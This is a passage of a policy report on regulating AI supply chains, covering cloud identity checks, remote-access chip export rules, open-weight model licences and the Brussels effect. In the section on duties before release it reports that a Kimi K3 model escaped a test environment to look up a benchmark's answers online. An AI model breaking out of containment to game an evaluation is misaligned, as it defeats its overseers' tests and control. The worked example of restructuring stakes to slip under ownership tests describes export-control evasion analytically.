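Misuse is harder to detect when someone spreads it across several sellers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had trained their own models on more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, collected through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Resellers spread such traffic across Anthropic's own service and other companies' clouds, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. A cloud company that checked only its own accounts would have seen only part of the traffic.

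### What the AI Act asks of a host

The AI Act has no separate role for a company that hosts models, although EU financial supervisors can oversee the largest cloud companies under DORA. A cloud company that offers a model or an AI system under its own name is a provider. If it resells another company's finished AI system, it is a distributor, or an importer if it brings a non-EU company's system to the EU market. Distributors and importers of a high-risk system have to check that the provider has completed the required paperwork.

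These categories leave out a marketplace that sells another company's model without building a product around it. The Act defines importers and distributors in terms of AI systems, so a company that resells only a model seems to be neither. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository as the provider. The developer is probably also the provider when a marketplace sells its model, although a marketplace, unlike a repository, also runs the model and collects the money.

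It is also unclear whether the German firm will need an Article 25 agreement with its host, though hosting could easily count as a service used in a high-risk system. The firm can add the terms to its hosting contract if it rents the machines itself, but it has no contract with the host if the developer rents them.

Fine-tuning through a marketplace makes it unclear who modified the model, because the customer chooses the training data, the cloud company holds the modified weights, and the developer owns the original. This uncertainty could matter for a customer that pays for a training run large enough to pass the Commission's one-third test.

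### Identity checks for foreign customers

The US government has concentrated on who rents computing power. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that US companies that rent out computing, storage and networks verify their foreign customers' identities, much as banks do before opening an account.

US cloud companies would have had to make their foreign resellers run identity checks too, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024). A reseller in Singapore, for example, would have had to comply to keep its American supplier. The proposal would also have let the department bar individual foreigners or whole countries from these services, according to *The long arm of US AI regulation reaches through the cloud*, a commentary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

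The proposal would also have required cloud companies to report any transaction with a foreigner that could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that the duty depended on "knowledge", which included awareness of a high probability. A cloud company could not have avoided reporting by deliberately not looking.

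Even so, the check would identify only the account holder. If the French bank rented computing power and let its Brazilian subsidiary log in through the same account, the cloud company would verify the bank and might never learn of the subsidiary.

The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalised the proposal. The AI-law database AGORA's entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed it as a proposal in March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the executive order behind the part of the proposal on AI training. Representative Josh Gottheimer drafted a bill in January 2026 that would have ordered the department to require identity checks. In June he and John Moolenaar introduced a weaker bill, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to the news agency IANS's *US Cloud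 Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

### Renting chips that a company cannot buy

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import advanced American chips could often rent them in another country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, had held since 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. The law firm Wiley traces this position in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

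BIS narrowed that position in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. Anyone who ships advanced chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if they know that it will supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered there. Data centres and chip exporters must check their customers' direct and indirect owners. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

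The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length, in bits, of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed, these would take a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. A company under the limit could therefore still train a capable model in that time, but a run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years.

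Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing in "linked" data centres, which share resources and work as one. This makes it harder to stay under the limit by splitting a training run between sites. The work of running a finished model is easier to split, because each site can serve different users independently. For example, ten unconnected data centres with 700 H100s each might all stay under the limit.

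The licence requirement still applies after the chips are sold. If a Malaysian data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, it needs a licence at that point, even if it was not party to the original export. Data centres that supplied such customers before the rule must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face possible export restrictions.

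But the rule applies only when somebody exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so on its face it does not stop a cloud company in Virginia from keeping a chip there and renting it to the same Chinese customer.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS close that gap. Export law already covers items inside the United States, and the bill would add remote access by foreigners to the activities that the law can control. In the House debate, Representative Bill Huizenga argued, "You can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill's definition includes access on a negligent basis, so BIS could write civil rules that penalise a cloud company for careless screening. The bill would not itself impose a licence requirement.

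The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, after an earlier version had stalled in the Senate, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The bill went to the Senate's banking committee and was still there in the summer, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

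Under the November rule, sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where BIS considers the risk of diversion high. Companies with an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. In the invented chain, if the French bank's Brazilian subsidiary wanted to run a model on its own advanced chips in São Paulo, its supplier would need a licence, but an American cloud company could bring in the same chips without a licence and rent them to the subsidiary.

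### Ownership tests and how to get around them

Checks like these depend on working out who owns the customer. The US Entity List names foreign companies to which exporters may not send controlled goods without a licence. In September 2025, BIS tried a simple percentage test in its Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on companies on this and certain other US lists to any company in which they held at least 50%, directly or indirectly. BIS counted the stakes of several listed companies together, so stakes of 30% and 25% met the threshold.

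Anthropic adopted its own test the same month, in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). It barred companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where it does not sell, such as China, even if the owner is not on any government list. The ban also covers companies controlled from such places in other ways. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the ban would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

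Suppose a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List owns 60% of a Singapore holding company. The Singapore company owns 50% of a Dubai holding company, which owns 50% of a Malaysian software firm.

| Company | Stake held by the company above | Chipmaker's share, multiplied down | Covered by the Affiliates Rule? | Over half under Anthropic's test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore holding company | 60% | 60% | Yes | Yes |
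| Dubai holding company | 50% | 30% | Yes | No |
| Malaysian software firm | 50% | 15% | Yes | No |

The Affiliates Rule covers all three companies, because each one that meets the 50% test counts as restricted when an exporter checks the next company in the chain. The chipmaker's 15% share of the Malaysian firm's profits is irrelevant. Anthropic's percentage test requires more than 50% ownership, so it does not cover the Dubai company, which is exactly half owned. If the chipmaker chose the Dubai company's directors, the ban on control could still apply, but Anthropic would have to find out who chose them.

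Now suppose the Singapore company sells a 1% stake in the Dubai company to a friendly investor and keeps 49%. The Affiliates Rule no longer covers the Dubai company or the Malaysian firm, although the chipmaker's share of the Malaysian firm has fallen only from 15% to 14.7%. An exporter that knew of the 49% stake would have to treat it as a warning sign, but it might not know, because some countries do not publish shareholders' names.

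Resale is simpler because it needs no ownership link. A reseller owned by two Malaysian founders passes every ownership percentage test and can resell its access to the chipmaker. The remote-access rule covers indirect supply, but only if the data centre or exporter has knowledge of it. Resellers have given Chinese AI companies access to Claude, so this route works in practice.

The Affiliates Rule has hardly been in force. BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025 after US–China trade talks (Caixin, *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年*, 2025). In November 2026, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the two countries' trade truce. A safety duty that depended on this test would lapse or return depending on trade talks. Even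 in force, the rule would restrict chip sales to the Malaysian firm but would not by itself stop the firm from renting them.

### China's draft controls on its own models

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or APIs, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

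Under the draft, the need for a licence depends on where the model runs. A Chinese developer could serve a customer in Munich from servers in Hangzhou without a licence, but would need one to install the same restricted model in a Frankfurt data centre. The United States, by contrast, has loosened its rules on models. Its November rule removed a never-enforced control on exporting the weights of advanced models, though it tightened the controls on chips.

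The Chinese draft would make it harder for a European bank to comply with data protection law. If the German firm used a restricted Chinese model, the bank would want the model to run in Europe, so that applicants' bank statements did not go to China and raise the problems that TikTok had. Running it in Europe would require a Chinese licence, and the arrangement that needs no licence would send the data to China.

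The exemption for remote access also makes the draft less effective against misuse. A person who wanted a model's help with a cyberattack would usually need only its answers, which the exemption allows. The controls would do more to keep foreign companies from copying a model's weights or running it beyond its developer's control.

### How much screening cloud companies should do

Cloud companies are an attractive place to screen customers because there are few large ones, they know how much computing each customer uses, and they can switch it off. Supporters of remote-access controls also argue that a ban on selling chips does little if the same buyer can rent them. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from a Washington advocacy group, makes this argument.

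Business groups objected to the 2024 proposal mainly on cost and effectiveness. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that identity checks would be costly, especially for small businesses, and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale. The department believed that many cloud companies and resellers already collected the information it wanted. If so, the extra cost would fall mostly on smaller companies that did not.

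A rough calculation with invented numbers supports part of the Chamber's argument. Suppose a cloud company has a million foreign accounts, 100 of which hide a banned owner. Its checks catch 80 of those and wrongly flag 1% of the rest, or about 10,000 accounts. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct, and thousands of customers with no banned owner would have to send documents to prove it. If the company checked only 2,000 customers that rent large clusters, 50 of whom hid a banned owner, the same checks would catch 40 and wrongly flag about 20.

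Checking only large customers is therefore cheaper and less intrusive, and billing records already show who they are without anyone reading their data. It suits training runs, which need many chips in one place, but does little about people who misuse a finished model through thousands of small accounts. Cloud companies and developers can address that misuse better by comparing patterns of suspicious use, but this raises harder privacy questions because some of the evidence is in customers' prompts.

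*Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from the trade association i2Coalition, asked the department to let cloud companies rely on customers' own certificates about their AI models. Cloud companies would then not have to inspect what their customers train, but a customer that hides its owner would probably sign a false certificate too. Certificates seem reasonable for ordinary customers if cloud companies check their largest customers themselves.

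The objection that customers will move elsewhere is strongest against rules that bind only American cloud companies, because a customer that disliked American identity checks could go to a foreign cloud that did not make them. Alibaba Cloud, for example, opened two data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor in June 2026, Computer Weekly's *Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* reported. The objection is weaker against the November rule, because that rule applies to advanced American chips in any foreign data centre. Customers could still avoid it by using Chinese chips, and will have more reason to as those chips improve.

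Screening for foreign owners would not help with the fault in the example, since the German firm and the French bank would pass every test. A marketplace's operator knows which accounts use a given version of a model. Operators already notify customers before they retire a version, and a developer could use the same channel to send its warning about irregular incomes to every account without learning who the customers are. The developer's contract with the cloud company would need to require the cloud company to forward such warnings promptly.

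## Open-weight models: duties carried by a licence

A cloud marketplace can forward a warning because every customer has an account, but running an open-weight model requires no account. Anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot read logs or suspend access. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that the company cannot see the inputs or outputs of a Llama model that somebody else runs.

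If the German firm built its credit scorer on a downloaded model, the Irish subsidiary would no longer be part of the supply chain. The developer might never learn that the firm exists. If the developer's testers found that the model misreads irregular incomes, they could post a warning on the model's download page, but the firm might not see it. Publishing a corrected version would not remove the old one from the firm's servers. The only legal tie between the developer and the firm would be the licence, a standard text that lets people use the model on certain conditions.

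The largest models are too big for most companies to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Its predecessor, Kimi K3, is a 1.56-terabyte download, and Willison (2026) noted on the day its weights came out that seven providers were already selling access to it through one marketplace. Most customers of these models still have an account with a provider, though usually not with the developer.

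### What three kinds of licence require

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) is the strictest of the licences compared here. Moonshot AI wrote its own licence for Kimi K3. Many other developers use a short, permissive, decades-old software licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0.

| | Llama 4 | Kimi K3 | MIT or Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | A long list in a separate policy | None beyond breaking the law | None |
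| What a redistributor must pass on | The whole agreement and a notice | The licence and copyright notice | The licence and copyright notice |
| Tests that count affiliates | More than 700 million monthly users | More than $20 million in revenue, for groups that sell model access | None |
| Excluded users | Companies and individuals based in the EU (multimodal models) | None | None |

Only the Llama licence passes on real limits on use. Anyone who distributes the model, or a product that contains it, must include the agreement, which incorporates the use policy. Whoever then uses the model agrees to the same terms directly with Meta, so the limits do not depend on each company copying them into its own contract. The policy also forbids letting others misuse the model. In a term close to the warning about freelancers, Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* requires a company to tell end users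 about known dangers of its AI system. A firm that knew its scorer understated some incomes would arguably have to tell the bank, but it would not have to tell Meta.

The two tests that count affiliates protect business interests. Under the Llama licence, a group with more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out needs Meta's permission. Under the Kimi licence, if a company or its affiliate sells access to language models and the group earns more than $20 million in any 12 months, the company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before commercial use. If a sister company of the German firm ran such a service, the German firm might need Moonshot's agreement to put K3 in its scorer, however small its own revenue.

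Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope openness and revenue at once but new US ban risks* points out that almost every cloud platform that resells models is above that threshold. Moonshot therefore gets a contract with each large host and could include safety terms. The terms known from one host, the US data company Databricks, are commercial. They forbid customers to remove notices from its hosted Kimi models or use the models to build competing ones.

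The wording of these custom licences can be hard to apply. *A new kind of badgeware license?* (Duan, 2025) discusses the licence for an earlier model, K2, and asks whether a product "uses" the model if the product's maker only cleaned some training data with it. The K3 licence keeps this wording in its rule that very successful products must display the model's name.

### Who counts as European under the Llama licence

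Meta attributed its exclusion of EU developers to regulatory uncertainty around the AI Act, according to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models*. The exclusion follows the legal person, as Meta explains in its answers to developers:

- The German firm could not build its scorer on Llama 4, because its principal place of business is in the EU.
- An American software firm could build the same scorer and sell it to the French bank, because the exclusion does not apply to end users.
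- The bank's Brazilian subsidiary could build its own, although its parent is French, but the bank itself could not take part.
- An American company could have programmers in its own Berlin office work on the model, but not programmers whom a German subsidiary employs.

Two people at neighbouring desks in Berlin could therefore have different rights to the same file, depending on which group company employs them.

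The exclusion probably does not take Meta outside the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines ask for a clear ban on EU use, but Meta lets companies from outside the EU sell products containing Llama there.

### Whether a licence binds people who never signed it

A contract binds only its parties, but a licence can bind strangers if copyright protects the work, because anyone who copies the work without meeting the licence's conditions has no permission and infringes. Courts have enforced open-source software licences in this way. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 case in which a French appeals court ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay substantial damages for breaking one.

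It is less certain that copyright protects a model's weights, because they are numbers produced by training rather than text written by a person. If it does not, the Llama terms are only a contract between Meta and whoever accepted them. Someone who got the weights from a friend could argue that they never agreed to the terms. Meta would reply that its licence treats use as acceptance, but that argument is weak against someone who never saw the licence.

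Meta can also end the licence if a user breaks it, and the user must then delete the model. But Meta would first have to find out about the breach, and it cannot check whether the user has deleted the model.

### How many licence terms survive on the way to an application

The contracts section had to use invented figures for the chance that a clause passes from one company to the next. For licences, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the category of licence stayed the same at each step from dataset to model to software project. The researchers collected data on 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from Hugging Face in April 2025, and used its labels to link models to their training data. They then searched GitHub, the main site for sharing software code, for 9,112 popular models, and analysed the code in each file to confirm that it loaded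 the model. They found about 136,000 projects using 6,999 of the models. A program read the projects' licence files, and the researchers sorted all the licences into categories.

| Licence category | Kept from dataset to model | Kept from model to application |
|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial use only | 20.7% | 6.7% |
| Share-alike (adaptations keep the same terms) | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| Permissive | 82.8% | 91.9% |

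If the two steps, from dataset to model and from model to application, were independent, a non-commercial condition on a dataset would survive both about 1.4% of the time. This loss of conditions matters most for licences written specifically for AI models, which often restrict use, as Meta's does. Only 0.4% of the applications built on models with such licences kept a licence of that kind, and most had a permissive licence instead.

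Under the researchers' rules, 35.5% of links from a model to an application broke the model's licence, compared with 17.5% of links from a dataset to a model. The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the rule that an application must carry the terms of a model's AI-specific licence. In about 85% of the violations, the model had an AI-specific licence and the application had a permissive one. Without those cases, the rate would be about 5%. Under the European Commission's compatibility table, which does not cover AI-specific terms, the rate was 3.2%.

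Another reason for caution about the 35.5% is that many projects on GitHub contain only code that downloads a model from Hugging Face when someone runs the program. The project's MIT licence then covers the code, while the model still arrives under its own licence, so the developer may not have dropped any legal condition. But a user who reads only the project's licence will not learn that the model's licence forbids some uses. The finding is therefore better evidence of what users see than of who broke the law. The researchers' figures also depend on people labelling their models correctly.

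In their 2026 audit of permissive licences, whose conditions are easy to meet, Jewitt and colleagues found that 95.8% of the models with a permissive label did not include the licence text. Even where a model had both the text and a copyright notice, only 121 of 2,104 links to applications (5.75%) preserved the notice.

Neither study traced whether safety documentation, such as test results or known limitations, is passed on when models are fine-tuned or merged (combining the weights of several models into one). The 2026 audit gives an indirect reason to doubt that it is, because only 29.6% of the models on Hugging Face named a base model, though some of the rest had none to name. If the maker of a fine-tuned model doesn't name its base model, people who download it cannot look up the original developer's warnings. Developers who do name the base model may still have changed its behaviour,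 so the original test results may no longer apply.

### What the AI Act lifts for open-source models

If providers of free and open-source models publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, the AI Act does not require them to write documentation for the authorities or for firms that build on the model. Those outside the EU also do not need a representative there. All of these providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

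The exemption does not cover all open-weight models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence is not free and open-source if it limits use above a certain number of users or requires a separate commercial agreement for particular uses. On that reading, the licences for Llama 4 and Kimi K3 do not qualify, and their developers must provide the full documentation. An MIT licence meets the definition. The Commission accepts narrow, proportionate limits for safety reasons, so a developer could ban the most dangerous uses and keep the exemption.

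A model with systemic risk loses all the exemptions for models and has extra duties whatever its licence, though enforcing them against a foreign developer is a separate problem. The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and Kimi K3.1 Pro could well have passed that threshold. It has about 104 billion active parameters, so at six operations per active parameter for each token, training on about 16 trillion tokens would be enough. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, used 14.8 trillion for its V3 model in 2024. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* also describes much more computing for further training than K3 had.

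The exemption for models does not cover high-risk systems built on them. The German firm would still have all its duties as the provider of a credit scorer if it released the scorer as open source.

The open-source exemption from Article 25(4)'s written agreements does not cover general-purpose models. The recitals suggest this is because many products can depend on one such model, and the firms that build them need to understand what it can do. The German firm could learn how an open-source spreadsheet sorter works by reading its code, but reading the model's 2.8 trillion weights would not show it how the model treats a freelancer's income. The developer knows more about how it trained and tested the model.

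That reason is sensible, but the result is odd. A developer that publishes a model under an MIT licence need not write documentation for the German firm, yet from December 2027 it may need a written agreement to help that firm, which it has never heard of. The MIT licence could hardly serve as that agreement, because it contains no promise of help and disclaims all warranties. The developer could publish standard terms for high-risk users, with an address for questions. Otherwise, the German firm would have to choose a model whose developer will sign an agreement.

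### Duties before release

Kimi K3 shows why many people want the original developer to carry duties before release. Moonshot published the model's weights on 27 July 2026. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the model drew scrutiny in August because it had escaped a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. The developer of a hosted model could have restricted it that day, but by then anyone could have a copy of K3. With open weights, one company can prevent misuse everywhere only until it publishes them.

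The reply is that a developer cannot foresee what thousands of strangers will do with a general-purpose model. Unlike the German firm, it has no French bank statements to test on. The companies that use the model are also easier to regulate, since a bank, for example, has a supervisor and is easy to locate. Relying on deployers' duties works well for faults like the one with freelancers' incomes, but it does little about a criminal who downloads a model to attack hospitals, because that person will ignore those duties.

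On the other side, developers argue that strict duties would end open release. Users can fine-tune a model until it stops refusing dangerous requests, so a developer answerable for every modified copy could comply only by keeping the weights private. Small companies and universities would be the first to stop publishing. Firms that run open models to keep their customers' data in-house would also lose a good option. The German firm, for example, could run a Chinese model on its own servers in Munich without sending any bank statements to China.

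That objection is strong against a duty to guarantee the outcome, but much weaker against a duty to test the model and remove dangerous skills. Moonshot did some of this before it released K3.1 Pro. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not extend what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts. Its predecessor, K3, had solved only 33.3%.

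Moonshot's standard also has a weakness that a law would need to avoid. By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7%, so K3.1 Pro did not exceed what people could already download. But if every developer may go as far as the best open model so far, one careless release raises the limit for all the others. A fixed limit on capability, measured after testers have tried to train away the model's refusals, would avoid this. It would restrict the most dangerous models to account holders and leave most open releases alone, though firms that want the very best model on their own servers would lose out.

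A waiting period would burden developers less. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps and paid service from 23 October and published the weights about 12 days later. Until then, it could still have withdrawn the model. For the most capable models, legislators could require a longer gap and access for outside testers during it, so that the developer could fix the problems they found before releasing the weights.

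## Spillover: when companies follow one jurisdiction's rules elsewhere

If one large country required a waiting period before developers could publish a model's weights, people everywhere would wait, because a download page serves the whole world. This is spillover, the effect of a rule on conduct where the rule does not apply. Unlike the other routes, spillover places no legal duty on anyone outside the country. A company follows the rule abroad because it finds that cheaper or better for business, and it can usually stop at any time.

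The best-known form of this spillover is the Brussels effect, a term the law professor Anu Bradford coined in 2012 for the EU's influence beyond its borders. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*, EU policymakers counted on this effect when they wrote the AI Act, which they meant as a blueprint for other countries.

### When one rule is cheaper than two

Bradford named five conditions under which the EU can set a worldwide standard by itself:

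- Market size: companies cannot afford to give up European customers.
- Regulatory capacity: the EU has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
- Stringent standards: the rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- Inelastic targets: whatever the law regulates cannot easily move away. Consumers in Lyon stay there, whereas capital can leave.
- Non-divisibility: companies cannot cheaply treat each market differently.

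The last condition is the most disputed one for AI, and it depends on how costs and benefits compare. Let D be the cost of running two versions, C the cost of following the strict rule where no law requires it, and B any benefit of doing so, such as customers' trust. A company follows the strict rule everywhere if D + B is greater than C.

Suppose an EU rule made the US developer correct the fault that understates freelancers' incomes. D would be large, because keeping the faulty model for customers elsewhere would mean hosting and updating two models. C would be close to zero, so the correction would reach São Paulo too.

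Suppose instead that the rule required the French bank to have a loan officer review every refusal. If the Brazilian subsidiary refuses 12,000 applications a month and a review takes ten minutes, following the rule there would take 2,000 hours a month, the work of about a dozen people. Limiting the reviews to France would cost almost nothing, because the two companies already have separate staff. The subsidiary would probably not review its refusals unless the bank expected some other benefit.

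Scholars call it the de facto Brussels effect when companies follow EU rules elsewhere, and the de jure Brussels effect when another legislature adopts a similar law. The first can lead to the second. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) describes how Guatemalan firms that export AI products to the EU would have to meet its rules, and would then probably lobby their own government to impose the same rules on competitors at home. Laws also spread by negotiation. Schwartz (2019) found that the EU's data protection law had spread partly through bilateral talks, in which the EU accepted different ways of reaching the "adequate" protection that allows data to flow freely.

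### What websites did after the GDPR

The best evidence on whether companies follow one jurisdiction's rules elsewhere comes from the GDPR. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) followed 110,706 websites from May 2017, a year before the law applied, to November 2018, six months after. They counted the outside companies' domains that each site contacted when its homepage loaded, for example to fetch advertisements or count visitors, and found an average of about 15. They separately counted the domains that also placed a cookie, a small file that lets the domain recognise the same visitor later.

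The study then sorted the sites by where their owners and audiences were. The GDPR does not apply if both are outside the EU, which was true of 61.9% of the sample.

| Website's owner | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside domains | Those with cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | In the EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU | Elsewhere | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Elsewhere | In the EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
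| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The figures are the immediate changes when the law took effect. Even sites outside its scope cut back, as the Brussels effect predicts, but the 2.2% drop is only about a third of one domain per site, and it did not last. By November 2018, sites in the last group contacted more outside domains than before the law. Their cookie use had returned to its earlier level by October. Cookie use then fell in all four groups, possibly because Apple's and Mozilla's browsers had begun to block tracking cookies.

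The study has no clean control group, since the law might have influenced any website in the world. Some owners in the last group may also have cut back because they were unsure whether the law covered them. That would still be an effect of the law, but it should fade as courts and regulators settle the law's scope.

### What American services promised Americans

Frankenreiter, in *Cost-Based California Effects*, studied privacy policies instead. He collected the policies of 693 websites nearly every week from November 2017 to October 2019 and found that rewriting rose sharply around May 2018. Between April and July 2018, half of the 357 US sites added at least 10% new text, up from 5.6% in a comparable earlier period.

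He then checked the policies of 150 of those US sites by hand for nine things the GDPR requires, such as a right to have data erased. By October 2018, 52 sites met more than half of the requirements for European users, but only 10 did so for Americans. Most sites that improved their policies had taken steps to keep Americans from benefiting. Pinterest, for example, showed everyone the same text but limited certain rights to users in Europe.

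Large companies differed in whether they applied the same policy everywhere, even within one corporate group. Facebook gave all users essentially the same new policy, while its subsidiary WhatsApp rewrote the German version and left the American one unchanged. Airbnb's April 2018 policy let any user ask for erasure, but by January 2019 the company offered full erasure only "in certain jurisdictions".

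Frankenreiter also tested whether the cost of running two versions explained which sites extended the rights. If so, sites with more European visitors should have been more likely to extend them, because covering their fewer other users would take less extra effort. Large sites should have been less likely to, because they could spread the fixed cost of a second version over more users. Among the 70 US sites that had strengthened their policies, he found no significant link with the share of European visitors, and larger sites were more likely to treat everyone alike. Dating and adult sites, whose customers have obvious reasons to care about privacy, were also more likely to do so. The sample is small, but the pattern suggests that reputation (B) mattered more than the cost of a second version (D).

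Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024) found more support for spillover in *Filling the Void*. Of the 177 firms they studied, 75% used the same privacy policy on their US and EU sites, and they concluded that the cost of complying with different standards within one firm drives spillover. In NYU Law's interview *Catching Spills*, they added that firms were more likely to extend the terms that were cheap to comply with. The strongest predictor was whether the firm had a physical presence in the EU.

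### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they counted different things. Frankenreiter coded Pinterest as giving Europeans more rights than Americans, but a comparison of its European and American policies would find them identical. So even if 75% of services have identical policies, most could still give Americans fewer rights.

Spillover also depends on the kind of change a company makes. If a website removes an advertising company's code from its homepage, the change applies to every visitor unless the site builds a second homepage, whereas a company can limit a right to Europeans with one sentence. Frankenreiter acknowledges that his method would miss changes to a site's design, which are harder to confine to one region.

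Even design changes become easier to confine to one jurisdiction over time. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, visited 525 globally popular websites from servers in ten countries. The sites contacted 50.5% fewer trackers when opened from Germany or Spain than from the other eight countries, so many of them now adjust their tracking to the visitor's location. Only 28% showed a cookie banner in all ten countries. The researchers call this a moderate Brussels effect, but think EU law works mainly as a "Brussels shield" that protects people in the EU but few others.

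Five of the eight non-EU countries in that study, including Brazil, also require consent before tracking. The researchers rated enforcement high only in Germany and Spain, and low in Brazil. A copied law seems to protect people less well than the original if nobody enforces it.

Other estimates vary widely. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review, cites a study in which the cookie load of US users fell by 46.7%, a much larger spillover than Peukert and colleagues found. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) provides evidence against a large spillover. Its main estimate is that the law removed about 3.9 trackers per publisher. If spillover had been large, using a comparison group with little exposure to EU law should have raised that estimate, but using US users of non-EU sites lowered it to about 2.9.

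The studies support a fairly narrow version of the theory. Spillover was strongest where a company had to change something shared across countries, and weakest where it could add a condition for each country. Some of the early effect disappeared as companies learned to separate their users by country.

### One model, many settings

A developer trains one model at great expense and serves it everywhere, but documents, default settings, filters and launch dates can all differ by country. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports both sides of the argument over whether the shared model or the parts that can vary matter more.

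On one view, attributed to Christoph (2026), the GDPR spread because firms had to rebuild their data systems and had no reason to keep a weaker one running elsewhere. AI compliance, by contrast, consists largely of risk assessments and disclosures that leave the model unchanged, so a developer can give European customers the full documentation and everyone else the minimum at little extra cost. The exception is the most advanced models, where a rule may eventually require changes to the model itself.

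Iradukunda (2025) argues, by contrast, that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the whole model. Making a different model for each market would be expensive, so the code becomes the worldwide minimum for companies that sign it.

Iradukunda is right about the parts of the code that involve changing a model before release, but the code also suggests measures applied outside the model.

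| Safety measure | Can a developer limit it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Only by training a second model |
| Training the model to refuse certain requests | Only by keeping a second version |
| Protecting the weights against theft | Hardly, since thieves could take any copy |
| Testing before release | Yes, by releasing elsewhere first |
| Filtering users' requests and the model's answers | Yes, by the account's country |
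| Reporting incidents to the AI Office | Yes |

The warning about freelancers' incomes is one of the measures that a developer can limit to one jurisdiction. It can add the fault to the documentation it gives European firms and leave the American version unchanged. The developer would probably still send everyone the same file, because hiding a known fault from some customers is awkward once others have it in writing. But a second document costs very little compared with a second model, and the developer might prefer not to give American customers evidence for a lawsuit.

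### Who signed the EU's code of practice

The Commission published the code in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains that developers that don't sign still have to comply with the AI Act, but may show their compliance in another way.

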